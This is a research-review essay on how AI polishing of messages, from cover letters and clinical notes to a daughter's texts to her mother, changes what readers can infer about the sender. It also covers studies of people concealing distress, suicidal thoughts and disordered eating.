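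The studies disagree about reputation. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers kept matching workers to jobs successfully because they could turn to work histories. If Galdin and Silbert are right that reputation reveals very little about ability, relying on work histories would fill jobs without putting the right people in them. Settling the question would require measuring how well people worked after the launch, not just whether they finished the job.

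### The cost to honest applicants and newcomers

Tailoring also became 36% less closely linked to callbacks in letters written without the site's tool, compared with 70% in letters written with it. This is discounting, or trusting a feature of a message less because AI may have produced it. The larger drop for assisted letters suggests that employers could sometimes recognise them. But they could not do so reliably, and they came to distrust unassisted letters somewhat too.

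Some of the supposedly unassisted letters must have come from ChatGPT without the researchers detecting it, so 36% may overstate the loss for letters that people wrote themselves. Applicants who spent as long as ever on their letters got less credit for the effort and also faced more competition. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the chance that any one application would succeed fell by more than half.

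The shift towards reputation is likely to hurt newcomers, who have no reviews to show. Cui and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure how newcomers fared. It could affect many people, because 84% of the applicants in Galdin and Silbert's later sample had never been hired on the site. Employers elsewhere often have no review scores, and Cui and colleagues expect the loss to be worse in settings such as college admissions and hiring for first jobs.

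Relying on track records may nevertheless be sensible. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who sees qualifications and work history but has to learn everything else from reports that applicants can manipulate. As applicants differ more in how easily they can do this, the best hiring rule for society comes close to ignoring the reports. Qian and Yu propose a compromise in which the employer takes people with strong records directly and lets some of the others compete through their reports. This would give some newcomers a way in, but the result is theoretical and no employer has tried it.

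Correcting an applicant's spelling and grammar seems to be harmless, because it does not make her look as if she has thought about the job. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which writing help without generative AI raised jobseekers' hires and wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. The help mainly fixed spelling and grammar, much like Version A of the daughter's message. The result fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers did not pay extra for clear English.

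### An experiment with known experts

On Freelancer.com, nobody knew for certain who was good. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, avoided this problem by recruiting 343 people whose experience they could check. Some wrote job pitches for data science and management consulting, and others wrote start-up pitches for retail and education. Each writer had experience in only one field of their pair but wrote as if expert in both. They wrote each pitch unaided and then could improve it with ChatGPT. About 800 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to be a real expert, knowing whether the writer could use ChatGPT.

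The evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher as pitches but gave their writers the same average chance of being experts, 45%. They were worse, however, at telling experts from non-experts. Their errors rose by 4% on a measure of how unsure they were and by 9% on a measure of how wrong they were in proportional terms. The average squared error, the simplest measure, rose by about 1%, which could be chance. Evaluators were also willing to pay 6 to 9% more for other evidence, such as a background check. In a follow-up survey, people most often preferred interviews as the alternative for hiring.

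The loss was small partly because the pitches had never revealed much about expertise. The published counts imply that evaluators put the chance that someone was an expert at about 47% on average for experts and about 43% for non-experts. Someone who answered 50% every time would have had a smaller average squared error than the evaluators did, with or without ChatGPT.

The effect was different for writers from countries where English is not the main language. Among them, ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than non-experts', and there was some evidence that evaluators then judged these writers more accurately. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an expert with weak English still knows her field's vocabulary and can steer the assistant. Without that help, her English hides what she knows. AI assistance can therefore make a text more informative if it removes an obstacle unrelated to what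 the reader wants to know.

### Clinical notes between colleagues

Colleagues also read each other's writing for signs of care and judgment. A doctor who takes over a patient relies on the previous doctor's note for the facts and for some idea of how sure that doctor was and what she thought mattered. Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 484 comments about such notes and patients' access to them, mostly from clinician forums on Reddit.

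One clinician reread some AI-written notes and found that they "sound nothing like me", although nothing in them was wrong. Atiku and Olakotan conclude that generic prose removes a cue colleagues use to decide how much weight to give a note. This is their interpretation, since the clinician was worried about having missed an error. Other comments support it more directly. One clinician had been keen to try the scribe "until I read some of my partners' notes". Another could not tell whether statements in AI notes described what had happened or what the software had filled in as typical.

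Much of the trouble is that the software does not select what matters. After one visit by a child with a metabolic disease, an AI scribe listed every known manifestation of the disease as a separate problem, each with its own plan, and left out the half-hour discussion with the family. A colleague reading that note might think the doctor had considered each problem. A detailed plan used to be at least weak evidence of thought because it took time to write, but now it may show only that the doctor signed the draft. One commenter wanted to split the note into AI text for billing and a section where doctors write freely for other doctors.

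These comments show that some clinicians distrust their colleagues' AI notes, but not how many do or whether anyone has misjudged a patient as a result. People annoyed with a tool are more likely to post about it, and other commenters were content to leave most of the AI's text unchanged.

### How far this applies to people who know each other

More than 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's data came from workers who had never worked for that employer, whereas relatives and close colleagues know each other and often want the same thing. Spence (2001) pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, that signalling is not complicated when both sides want accurate information to get through. A doctor who is unsure loses nothing by writing "I'm not certain about this", and her colleague has every reason to believe it. AI notes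 cause trouble between such colleagues mainly by leaving that sentence out. Galdin and Silbert expect AI to damage writing meant to persuade, but think it could improve writing meant to inform, because it makes information easier to provide.

The daughter's message could be of either kind. If she wants her mother to know that she is unwell, she can say so. If she wants to reassure her mother whether or not she is well, she is much like the unsuitable applicant. A warm, orderly message probably takes more effort to write when she is exhausted than when she is well, so in Spence's terms it is some evidence that she is well. With an assistant, it takes almost no effort whether she is exhausted or well.

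The daughter's cheerful tone was probably never strong evidence of how she was feeling, though. A cover letter that took a minute and a half could be informative because freelancers apply for many jobs, with little chance of winning each one, so small savings of effort matter to them. The daughter is writing one message to someone she loves, and she would probably make the effort to sound cheerful even on a bad day, so her tone wouldn't distinguish a good day from a bad one. The percentages from Freelancer.com therefore can't be applied to families.

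Effort matters more when the reader values the effort itself. A grandmother who receives a letter on her 80th birthday is pleased that someone spent an evening thinking about her, and a letter that took ten seconds is not evidence of that, however well it reads. The hiring studies don't measure this loss, because employers were looking for competence rather than affection.

Discounting could also spread differently in a family. Employers distrusted honest letters because they could not tell them from the rest. A mother may know that one of her children uses ChatGPT for everything and the other never does. If she has doubts, she can ask or telephone, much as an employer can interview an applicant. The daughter also has no rivals whose polished messages force her to polish her own.

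In one respect, however, the mother has less to fall back on than an employer does. Employers could turn to work histories because ability changes slowly, so past work is evidence of future work. Distress can come on within weeks, so although knowing her daughter for thirty years will help the mother interpret a message, she cannot work out from that history alone how her daughter is this Sunday.

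## Whether recipients notice AI help or allow for it

Whether a polished message misleads the mother depends on how she thinks her daughter wrote it. If she discounts the calm tone of Version B because an assistant may have supplied it, she learns little from the tone but isn't misled. If she assumes that her daughter chose every word, she credits her daughter with a calm tone that came from the assistant.

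Readers can also make too much allowance for AI help. A mother who suspects AI behind every cheerful text will worry even when her daughter is doing well. Her daughter then won't be able to reassure her by text, even by writing every word herself.

To allow for AI help by the right amount, a reader has to recognise AI writing or have a realistic idea of how common it is and keep that in mind. Experiments suggest that people are bad at recognising AI writing and rarely think about it unless something reminds them.

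### Recognising AI text

In 2019 Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues ran three experiments on whether people trust Airbnb hosts less when they believe AI wrote the hosts' profiles. Participants trusted hosts less only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of profiles written by people and by AI. They then mistrusted hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written or seemed so to them. The researchers called this the replicant effect. People also receive a mixture of human and AI messages in everyday life, so the result suggested that readers would become more suspicious as AI writing spread.

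Suspecting AI help is useful to readers only if they suspect the right messages. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman had 4,600 people judge whether a person or an AI had written the self-descriptions in professional, dating and hospitality profiles. The participants couldn't tell, and they relied on plausible but mistaken rules, such as taking first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. A language model can easily produce all of these, and the researchers showed that readers found AI text with such features more human than text written by people.

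These rules might occasionally work on polished messages, since van Nuenen found that current models remove many contractions and some first-person pronouns when they improve a story. But they would not help the mother, because Version B has contractions and, unlike her daughter's own draft, uses "I". It would look more human than the draft under these rules.

### What readers assume when nobody mentions AI

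In most studies of AI-written messages, the researchers tell participants that AI was involved. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, studied what happens when nobody mentions it, as in ordinary life. In November 2024 they asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the group, the email was a close friend's thank-you message, an application to work as a nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, each about 230 words long. Neither the recruitment notice nor the instructions mentioned AI.

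After reading the email, some participants described Alex right away. The others first read a short explanation of AI chatbots and then learned that Alex had written every word, that a chatbot had written the entire text, or that either was possible. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, friendliness, intelligence and trustworthiness. Zhu and Molnar combined these ratings into one score, with zero as the average across all participants.

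| What readers learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it all | −0.94 |

The fall from 0.39 to −0.94 is the disclosure penalty, the drop in a recipient's opinion of the sender on learning that AI helped. It is very large by the standards of psychology. If the scores follow a bell curve, then about 88% of the time, a randomly chosen reader who credited Alex with the email would think better of him than a randomly chosen reader who credited the chatbot. One participant wrote that they would be "very upset and hurt" that Alex had not thanked them himself.

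Readers who were told nothing about the source did not react this way. They rated Alex as highly as readers who were told he had written the email himself, although they were all reading text written by ChatGPT.

Zhu and Molnar also worked out how likely readers thought it was that AI had written the email, without asking them directly. They assumed that an uncertain reader averages two impressions, weighting each by its probability:

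I(uncertain) = p × I(AI) + (1 − p) × I(human)

Here I(AI) and I(human) are the impressions of readers who knew the source, and p is the perceived chance that AI wrote the text. Rearranging gives p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or a little over 19%. Readers reminded about chatbots therefore behaved as if there were roughly a one-in-five chance that Alex had used one. For readers who were told nothing, the same calculation gives zero, though the figure could be as high as about 6% given the sampling error in their ratings.

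A second experiment seven months later, with 654 new participants, gave the same result. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the experiment used shorter, more casual writing, including a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. The apology is similar to the message the daughter sends her mother. Readers who were told nothing about AI assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as someone who had definitely written the message alone.

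According to the University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, people who used AI at least every other day assumed, like everyone else, that a human had written a message when nobody told them otherwise. When they knew that AI had written it, they were slightly more forgiving than others.

Zhu and Molnar offer several explanations. Few people have received a convincing message and later found out that AI wrote it. Wrongly accusing a friend may also seem worse than being naive, although this can't be the full explanation, because the participants were rating an imaginary person in private. Finally, people may prefer to believe that their friends write to them personally. The participants estimated that 42% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message to someone, but that only 34% of the people close to them had.

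Lack of attention probably explains more than any of these. Telling readers that the email might have come from a chatbot gave them no information about Alex in particular, yet it lowered their opinion of him from 0.43 to 0.13. They evidently knew that chatbots write such emails but had not considered that this might be one.

These experiments are limited as evidence about polishing because they used imaginary scenarios and compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by a person, whereas polishing mixes the two. Zhu and Molnar note that mixed text is especially hard to detect, so readers are unlikely to be more alert to it than to text written entirely by AI.

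### How much suspicion would be reasonable

Zhu and Molnar conclude that even the readers reminded about chatbots were too trusting, because 46% of participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is misleading because 46% is the share of people who used AI at least once, not the share of messages that AI wrote. On average, participants had used it for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and they presumably sent other messages on those days without it. The figure also counts light editing, while readers were judging whether a chatbot had written the whole email. A guess of 19% may therefore have been about right, or even too high, although long, formal emails like Alex's are more likely to come from AI than most messages are.

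The finding about readers who heard nothing is much harder to explain away, because a chance of zero is clearly too low. Their situation is also the one that resembles the mother's.

People do expect others to use AI, so a general belief that nobody uses it does not explain this. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, describes two studies by Purcell and colleagues, which asked 477 British and 765 American adults about tools that change a person's text, voice or appearance on video. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Americans rated the likelihood that other people would use such tools at 71, and that they would use them themselves at 40. The British sample showed the same gap.

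Purcell and colleagues collected these answers in 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools were widely used, and "others" could mean anyone from relatives to strangers. The numbers are therefore poor estimates of what people expect now. But they suggest that someone can expect people in general to use AI and still not suspect it in the message she is reading. The mother may think that everyone uses ChatGPT these days and still not suspect that her daughter used it for her text about Sunday.

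Even a reader who made the connection might know that AI helped write one in five of the messages she receives, but not which ones. If she discounted them all a little, she would be right on average, but she would still trust Version B too much, because an assistant wrote it, and her daughter's unaided messages too little.

### How suspicion starts and spreads

In October 2026, Cao and Li published two experiments in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* on what happens when a reader does begin to suspect AI. Lee (2026) summarises the results in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on AI-written apologies. In one, 546 people played an instructor on an education platform who receives an apology from a student. In the other experiment, 561 people played a teacher who receives a letter of thanks. Most participants were Chinese university students aged 18 to 24.

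The messages carried a clear sign that AI had been involved, an ambiguous sign, or none. Readers found messages with an ambiguous sign less sincere than messages with none, and messages with a clear sign less sincere still. These signs accounted for about 14% of the variation in perceived sincerity for apologies and 9% for thanks, once other factors in the experiment were set aside.

Participants who first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of the next message they read, even though it showed no sign of AI. Their suspicion made the message seem less sincere and, in the experiment with thank-you letters, made them less inclined to return the kindness. Cao and Li call this the sequential replicant effect.

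The result fits with Zhu and Molnar's. A reminder that AI exists changes how people read a message, even when the message itself gives no reason for doubt. This can be reasonable, because AI help often leaves no visible trace in polished text, so a reader who learns that AI use is common should trust messages without such traces a little less. But people who wrote their own apologies also lose some trust, much as applicants who wrote their own cover letters did when employers discounted everyone's. How long the effect lasts outside an experiment is unknown. A video that people watched minutes earlier is fresher in their minds than a news story from last month.

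Readers' suspicion may also depend on a message's tone. *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. This bias is useful to someone worried about hidden distress, because a cheerful message could falsely reassure her. Version C, with its exclamation mark and "feeling great", might arouse more doubt than Version B, in which the sender admits to a bad night and asks for a quiet day, because a modest complaint makes the rest of a message more believable.

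### What readers conclude when they know

The disclosure penalty could arise because readers see AI help as a sign of bad character, or because they think the message no longer tells them much about the sender. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. They reasoned that if AI use is a bad sign in itself, it should lower readers' opinion of the sender whatever the message says. If it only weakens the message as evidence, it should make the sender of a kind message seem less kind and the sender of an unkind message seem less unkind.

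In their first study, 119 people read a message from a friend called John about a neighbourhood event that had gone badly. John either apologised or blamed the reader. For half the participants, a label stated that AI had helped to write parts of the message. Participants then rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate like this, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. Khadpe and colleagues turned the two ratings into a score:

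score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

A score near 1 means the message points to a warm sender, a score near 0 means a cold one, and 0.5 means neither. Without the label, the apology scored 0.75 and the blame 0.39, but with the label both scored 0.50.

In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth directly on a scale from 1 to 7. This time John might also thank the reader or brag about his own part in a success.

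| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem clearly less warm when he thanked or apologised, but not when he bragged or blamed. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI help makes a message less revealing of its sender.

The evidence for this is good for kind messages but weaker for unkind ones. The small rises for brags and blames could be chance, as could the change in the score for blame in the first study. Readers might also have held the AI use against John in general but taken his unkind words less seriously, and the two effects cancelled out. The label lowered ratings of John's competence from 4.70 to 4.09 across all four messages, which is some sign of this. With about 35 people in each group, the study is too small to rule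 it out.

Participants' own explanations support the milder interpretation. When asked why John had used AI, they most often supposed that he needed help finding the right words. Only 9 of the 145 reasons counted reflected badly on how much he cared. Another 30 concerned the sensitivity of the topic, with one reader suggesting that John "was struggling with how to convey his emotions". If the mother knew that an assistant had worked on Version B, she might think something similar and ask her daughter what she had found so hard to say. However, these experiments all measured what readers thought of the sender's character and abilities, not whether readers of a labelled message revise their view of how the sender is feeling.

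Zhu and Molnar's second experiment suggests that perceived effort partly explains the penalty. Dolan reports that readers who knew AI had written a message thought the sender had spent less time and mental effort on it and that it reflected the sender's real feelings less accurately. Their judgments of mental effort and accuracy together accounted for the whole penalty.

The amount and kind of help also matter. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, a PsyPost article, describes a survey of 1,158 American professionals, who each read about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The descriptions varied the amount of AI help, from light to heavy, and whether the sender was the participant or the participant's supervisor. The main finding was that managers who write with AI seem less sincere. Glikson and Asscher's *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work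 context* reports three studies of apologies between colleagues who speak different languages. According to Lee's summary, authenticity and willingness to forgive both fell when the apologiser used AI, but using only one function of the tool had no clear negative effect. Zhu and Molnar describe this limited use as translation or grammar correction, which is the kind of help that produced Version A.

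Some researchers have found no penalty. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (2026), Dubé showed 307 people ten AI-written answers from the dating profile of a potential partner. Whether the answers were labelled as human or AI had no significant effect on how close or attracted participants felt. How good and how human the answers seemed mattered more. But these participants were considering an AI as a possible partner, not discovering that a human partner had used one. Lee also mentions a review of research on news articles. The ten studies in it that isolated the effect of disclosing AI use found no consistent loss of trust. People read news for information, so the writer's effort may matter less to them.

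### Why readers seldom find out

If senders lose credit for AI help that recipients know about but not for help that goes unmentioned, they have a reason to keep quiet. The main risk is that someone else will reveal the help. Schilke and Reimann (2025) examined this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, recruiters and investors. Lee reports that people who disclosed their own use of AI at work lost some trust, but those exposed by someone else lost the most. The loss was smaller among readers who viewed technology favourably.

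Suppose a purely self-interested sender would lose 10 points of trust by admitting to AI help and 20 if she were found out. With these invented numbers, she is better off keeping quiet as long as the chance of being found out is below one half. For a private text, that chance is probably tiny, since readers rarely suspect anything and nobody else sees the draft. Being found out would therefore have to lose her many times more trust than admitting it before she would be better off being honest.

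Readers contribute to this problem. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) had 547 people judge texts written by a person alone, a person with AI help, or AI alone. Lee reports that the participants thought it important for writers to disclose AI use but gave lower marks to texts with a disclosure. The penalty may shrink as AI help becomes ordinary, as it has for spellcheckers, and labels could make disclosure less of a personal choice. For now, if a daughter doesn't mention AI, her mother can't take that as evidence that she wrote alone.

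The disclosure experiments are of limited use for understanding daily life, because they measure how people react to information that recipients of private messages hardly ever get. That reaction explains why senders hide AI help, but the experiments without disclosure better show how readers treat AI-assisted messages.

### Lower trust without worse judgement

Trusting a sender less does not necessarily change how accurately someone judges that sender. The most direct test of whether AI changes people's accuracy uses video rather than text. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 Americans six short clips each of people talking about someone they knew. The speakers told the truth in three clips and lied in the other three. The researchers left some clips unaltered. In others, they used Microsoft Teams to smooth the speaker's skin, adjust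 the lighting and replace the background, or to replace the speaker with an animated avatar.

When participants saw all three kinds of clip, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.50 for the original videos, 0.48 for the retouched ones and 0.42 for the avatars. When they saw only one kind, retouching made no detectable difference and avatars lowered trust by only about 0.03. As with the replicant effect, people trusted a speaker with an avatar less mainly when other speakers showed their faces. AI processing also made participants less confident in their judgements.

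Participants were as good at telling lies from truths with an avatar as with a real face, and they weren't more likely to accuse the avatars of lying. They believed roughly 60% of the clips in every condition, though only half were true. Navajas Fernández and colleagues doubled their planned sample during the study because the effects they were looking for were small, but they could still have missed a change in accuracy of a few percentage points.

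This is probably because participants' accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall. In earlier research, people's accuracy at detecting lies averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The bonus payments in this experiment suggest a similar level of accuracy. Participants earned an extra $2 if they judged at least five of the six clips correctly, and 289 of them (about 14%) did. Random guessing would earn the bonus about 11% of the time, and an accuracy of 54% about 15% of the time.

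Navajas Fernández and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that liars' faces give them away and that viewers can learn to spot the signs. It fits better with communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people believe others unless something makes them suspicious, and that they judge mainly by whether a story is plausible and coherent. An avatar hides a speaker's expression but doesn't change the story.

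The best reason to doubt that recipients lose much from AI polishing is that people may read cues in text as badly as they read them on faces. Some evidence points the other way. Employers on Freelancer.com could tell something about applicants' effort from their proposals before ChatGPT made them easy to write. But details about the job helped them do this, and those are easier to notice than a slight change in the use of "I".

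### Why a mother differs from a stranger

The video experiments test whether people can detect lies. In Version B the daughter doesn't lie, and her mother has to notice that she is unwell. People who try to hide distress may control what they say about it but still write at odd hours, drop their usual jokes or apologise too often. A reader can notice these changes without judging whether any particular sentence is true. People's poor accuracy at detecting lies therefore doesn't imply that the mother would be equally poor at noticing distress.

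The participants also didn't know how the speakers normally behaved. They watched each stranger for about 40 seconds and never saw the same person twice. Someone who looks away while talking may be lying or may always do that. The mother knows what is normal for her daughter, so she may notice a change that a stranger would miss, unless an assistant has made every message equally smooth.

Her knowledge of her daughter's life is harder to remove. If people judge mostly by whether a story makes sense, she is well placed to doubt Version C. She may remember that her daughter had the week off and wonder how it could have been so busy. Version B is harder to doubt, since a bad night's sleep fits with almost anything she knows.

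But closeness may also make her less watchful. Zhu and Molnar's participants thought that the people close to them used AI for messages less than other people did, and a mother who has trusted her daughter's texts for years has no obvious reason to wonder who wrote them. She would be better than a stranger at noticing something wrong if she looked, but she may be less likely to look. Researchers have not yet measured whether this ability or this lack of suspicion matters more when the message comes from someone the reader loves.

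## Hiding distress from family and clinicians

An assistant can turn the daughter's draft into Version B even if she doesn't want to hide anything. But many people do want to hide their distress, and they managed to long before software could help. What an assistant adds depends on how well they already hide it without one.

### A lasting tendency to hide

Self-concealment is a lasting tendency to hide distressing personal information from others. In *Self-Concealment*, Larson and Chastain (1990) specified that the information is private and that the person is aware of it and actively keeps it from others. By this definition, a woman who has not yet admitted to herself that she is depressed isn't concealing her depression, though she may still mislead her mother about it.

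Self-concealment is narrower than privacy, since someone may keep her salary private without finding it distressing. It also differs from secrecy, which is the intention to keep a particular piece of information from someone. A secret can be pleasant, like a surprise party, and a person who hides one thing may be open about everything else. Self-concealment also differs from low self-disclosure, which means saying little about oneself. A quiet person may still answer honestly when asked how she is. Self-concealment can also occur in someone talkative, who may describe her whole week but leave out that she cries every night.

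The daughter's message about Sunday is not evidence of self-concealment, because self-concealers regularly keep such things from people, with or without an assistant.

Larson and Chastain measured the tendency with ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for a total between 10 and 50. Some statements describe a habit, such as "When something bad happens to me, I tend to keep it to myself." Others are about having painful secrets, fearing to let one slip, or having a secret so private that the person would lie if asked about it. The 306 people in the original study, mostly women in the caring professions, scored 26 on average. When 43 students answered twice, four weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.81, so the scale measures something that lasts at least four weeks.

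Scores on this scale correlated at only −0.27 with self-disclosure. That figure probably understates the link, because the disclosure questionnaire asked what people would tell a stranger, and many people who hide nothing from their friends would tell a stranger very little. Later studies that used a questionnaire about sharing distress found an average correlation of −0.37, still far from the −1 that would make concealment the exact opposite of disclosure.

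### Links with distress and with seeking help

Larson, Chastain and colleagues (2015), in a review also called *Self-Concealment*, found 137 studies that had used the scale, with more than 40,000 participants. They pooled the correlations from 92 of those studies.

| Measure compared with self-concealment | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.40 | 0.37 to 0.43 |
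| Anxiety | 0.38 | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| Social support | −0.39 | −0.45 to −0.33 |
| Health of romantic relationships | −0.50 | −0.62 to −0.36 |
| Favourable attitude to seeking help | −0.29 | −0.36 to −0.22 |
| Progress and results in therapy | −0.36 | −0.49 to −0.22 |

Concealment is linked to depression much more strongly than the use of "I" is. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 63 of every 100 people who conceal more than the median person are also more depressed than the median person, compared with 53 of every 100 people who use "I" more than the median person.

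People who conceal a lot have a reason to seek therapy because they are distressed, but they tend to view counselling less favourably than others do. Those who do go are more likely than other clients to keep secrets relevant to their treatment, so a therapist may see many such people without knowing what they hide.

Larson and Chastain concluded that self-concealment harms mental and physical health. It explained an extra 7% of the variation in depression after they controlled for trauma, social support and self-disclosure. But participants answered all the questions at one time, and statistical controls cannot show whether concealment or depression came first. Concealing distress might cause depression by cutting people off from support. Depression might also make people ashamed and so more inclined to conceal, or something else, such as an unhappy childhood, might cause both.

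Part of the correlation may also come from overlap between the questions. Someone who agrees that her secrets have tormented her, or that she has negative thoughts about herself that she never shares, has already reported some distress.

A recent study has both problems. In *The effect of self-concealment on post-traumatic stress symptoms in breast cancer patients*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reported a correlation of 0.47 between the two among 257 Chinese patients. The patients filled in the questionnaires only once, so the data can't show an effect, despite the title. The stress questionnaire also counts avoiding reminders of the illness as a symptom, and a woman who avoids reminders will probably avoid talking about the illness too. In *Measurement Invariance and Psychometric Properties of the Self-Concealment Scale in Iran*, Niroumand Sarvandani, Luo and colleagues (2026) found correlations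 of 0.35 to 0.37 between self-concealment and depression, anxiety and stress. Finding the link in another country makes it more certain but doesn't show that self-concealment causes distress.

Larson and colleagues suspect that hiding something does most harm when the person also longs to tell it, because the conflict between the two urges wears them down. They do not think keeping a secret is harmful in itself. The theory is still largely untested, but if it is right, a daughter who is content for her mother not to know about one bad week loses little by hiding it.

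### A stronger wish to hide, but no special skill

*Self-concealment predicts use of secrecy and attitude toward secrecy* (Blomqvist, Csizmazia and Van der Hallen, 2025) compared 220 people, mostly students, who scored in the top or bottom quarter on the self-concealment scale. Participants went through a list of 38 experiences that people often keep secret. High self-concealers had at some point kept secret 83% of the listed experiences they had had, compared with 69% for low self-concealers. High self-concealers also viewed secrecy more positively.

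Yet the two groups rated their own ability to keep secrets almost identically, at 3.53 and 3.50 out of 5. This is notable because comparing only the extremes usually makes a difference easier to find.

This suggests that an assistant might help people who are eager to hide their distress but lack the skill to do it. Someone who badly wants to seem well may be unable to write an even, friendly message on a bad day, and an assistant can write it for her. If this hypothesis is right, AI help will change messages most for the people who most want to hide their distress, and their relatives will lose more information than the relatives of people who only want their spelling corrected.

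Nobody has tested this, and it could easily be wrong. Both groups rated themselves above the middle of the scale, so perhaps neither needs help. These ratings are only opinions, and Blomqvist and colleagues did not check whether anyone's secrets had stayed secret. Skill at keeping secrets, which mostly requires silence, also may not carry over to choosing words that make a person sound well. A test of whether relatives miss distress in polished messages could also check this by comparing high and low self-concealers.

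### How often people hide suicidal thoughts

People hide even the most serious distress without AI. Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues pooled 94 studies in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, covering more than a million people who had thought about, planned or attempted suicide, and found that only 46% had told anyone. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 12% to 82%. In Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*, one of the researchers adds that an estimated 38% of people who had suicidal thoughts in the past month had told someone.

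Those figures cover telling anyone, including friends and relatives. The closest figure for clinicians comes from a review of 22 studies by the psychologist Joseph Obegi. About half of patients with suicidal thoughts deny having them, according to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). Denying suicidal thoughts goes further than not mentioning them, and it falsely reassures the clinician. The studies all appeared between 2000 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI help cannot be the main reason clinicians miss suicidal thoughts.

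The evidence is mixed on whether the people in most danger hide the most. Hallford and colleagues found that disclosure was less common among people who had died by suicide than in surveys of the living. But studies of people who have died rely on what others recorded or remembered, so they miss some disclosures. In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, a Dutch survey, 48% of the 719 adults who had thought of suicide in the past year had not disclosed it. They were lonelier than those who had, but less likely to be severely distressed or to have the thoughts often. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts is not necessarily at the highest risk, but may have fewer people around who could notice.

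Fear is a common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) analyses the answers of 66 therapy clients who had concealed such thoughts from their therapist. According to *When the clinician becomes the manager*, 70% of them feared practical consequences, above all being hospitalised against their will. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. *When the clinician becomes the manager* also warns that a patient who conceals her intent can still turn up, cooperate and complete a safety plan, which sets out what she will do in a crisis.

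Some people tell only part of the truth. In *I just held it to myself*, a paper on suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, one woman said she told her therapist that she had such thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them. As with Version B, everything she said was true. A therapist who hears part of the truth may think they have heard the worst and worry less than they would about a patient who refused to talk.

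People also hide distress to protect others or to keep up an appearance. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* examined 90 TikTok videos and found fear of punishment-like consequences, such as hospital, in 34% of them and a wish to manage other people's feelings and impressions in 31%. People who post videos about hiding their problems are an unusual group, so the percentages are weak evidence about anyone else. Someone afraid of hospital can simply leave out whatever might send them there, but someone who wants to seem cheerful needs a cheerful message, which an assistant is good at writing.

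### Deliberate denial of disordered eating

In *Examining the Factor Structure and Subgroup Invariance*, Howard, Hawn and colleagues (2026) define denial of disordered eating as consciously leaving out, concealing or misrepresenting the behaviour. They note that most people who do this want to avoid a label and its stigma, while others see the behaviour as part of who they are, or value the feeling of control and fear that someone will intervene.

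An existing questionnaire asks how often people have misled others about their eating in the past month, for example by claiming to have eaten when they had not. Howard and colleagues tested it on 3,285 students and found that its twelve questions did not all measure the same thing. A set of seven questions about hiding restricted eating worked better. In earlier research, scores on the full questionnaire correlated at only 0.30 with general self-concealment, so a person can be open about most troubles and still hide how they eat.

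The study also illustrates a basic difficulty in all this research, which relies on people to report their own dishonesty truthfully. Howard and colleagues removed 679 students, 17% of those otherwise eligible, because their answers to other questions suggested that they were presenting their eating too favourably. Those removed may include the students best at denial.

Polishing probably matters less here than for low mood. A mother who eats with her daughter can see what her daughter eats, and a false statement about dinner doesn't need polished wording. The assistant could matter more if the daughter lives far away and her mother knows about her meals only through messages.

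### Sophie Rottenberg

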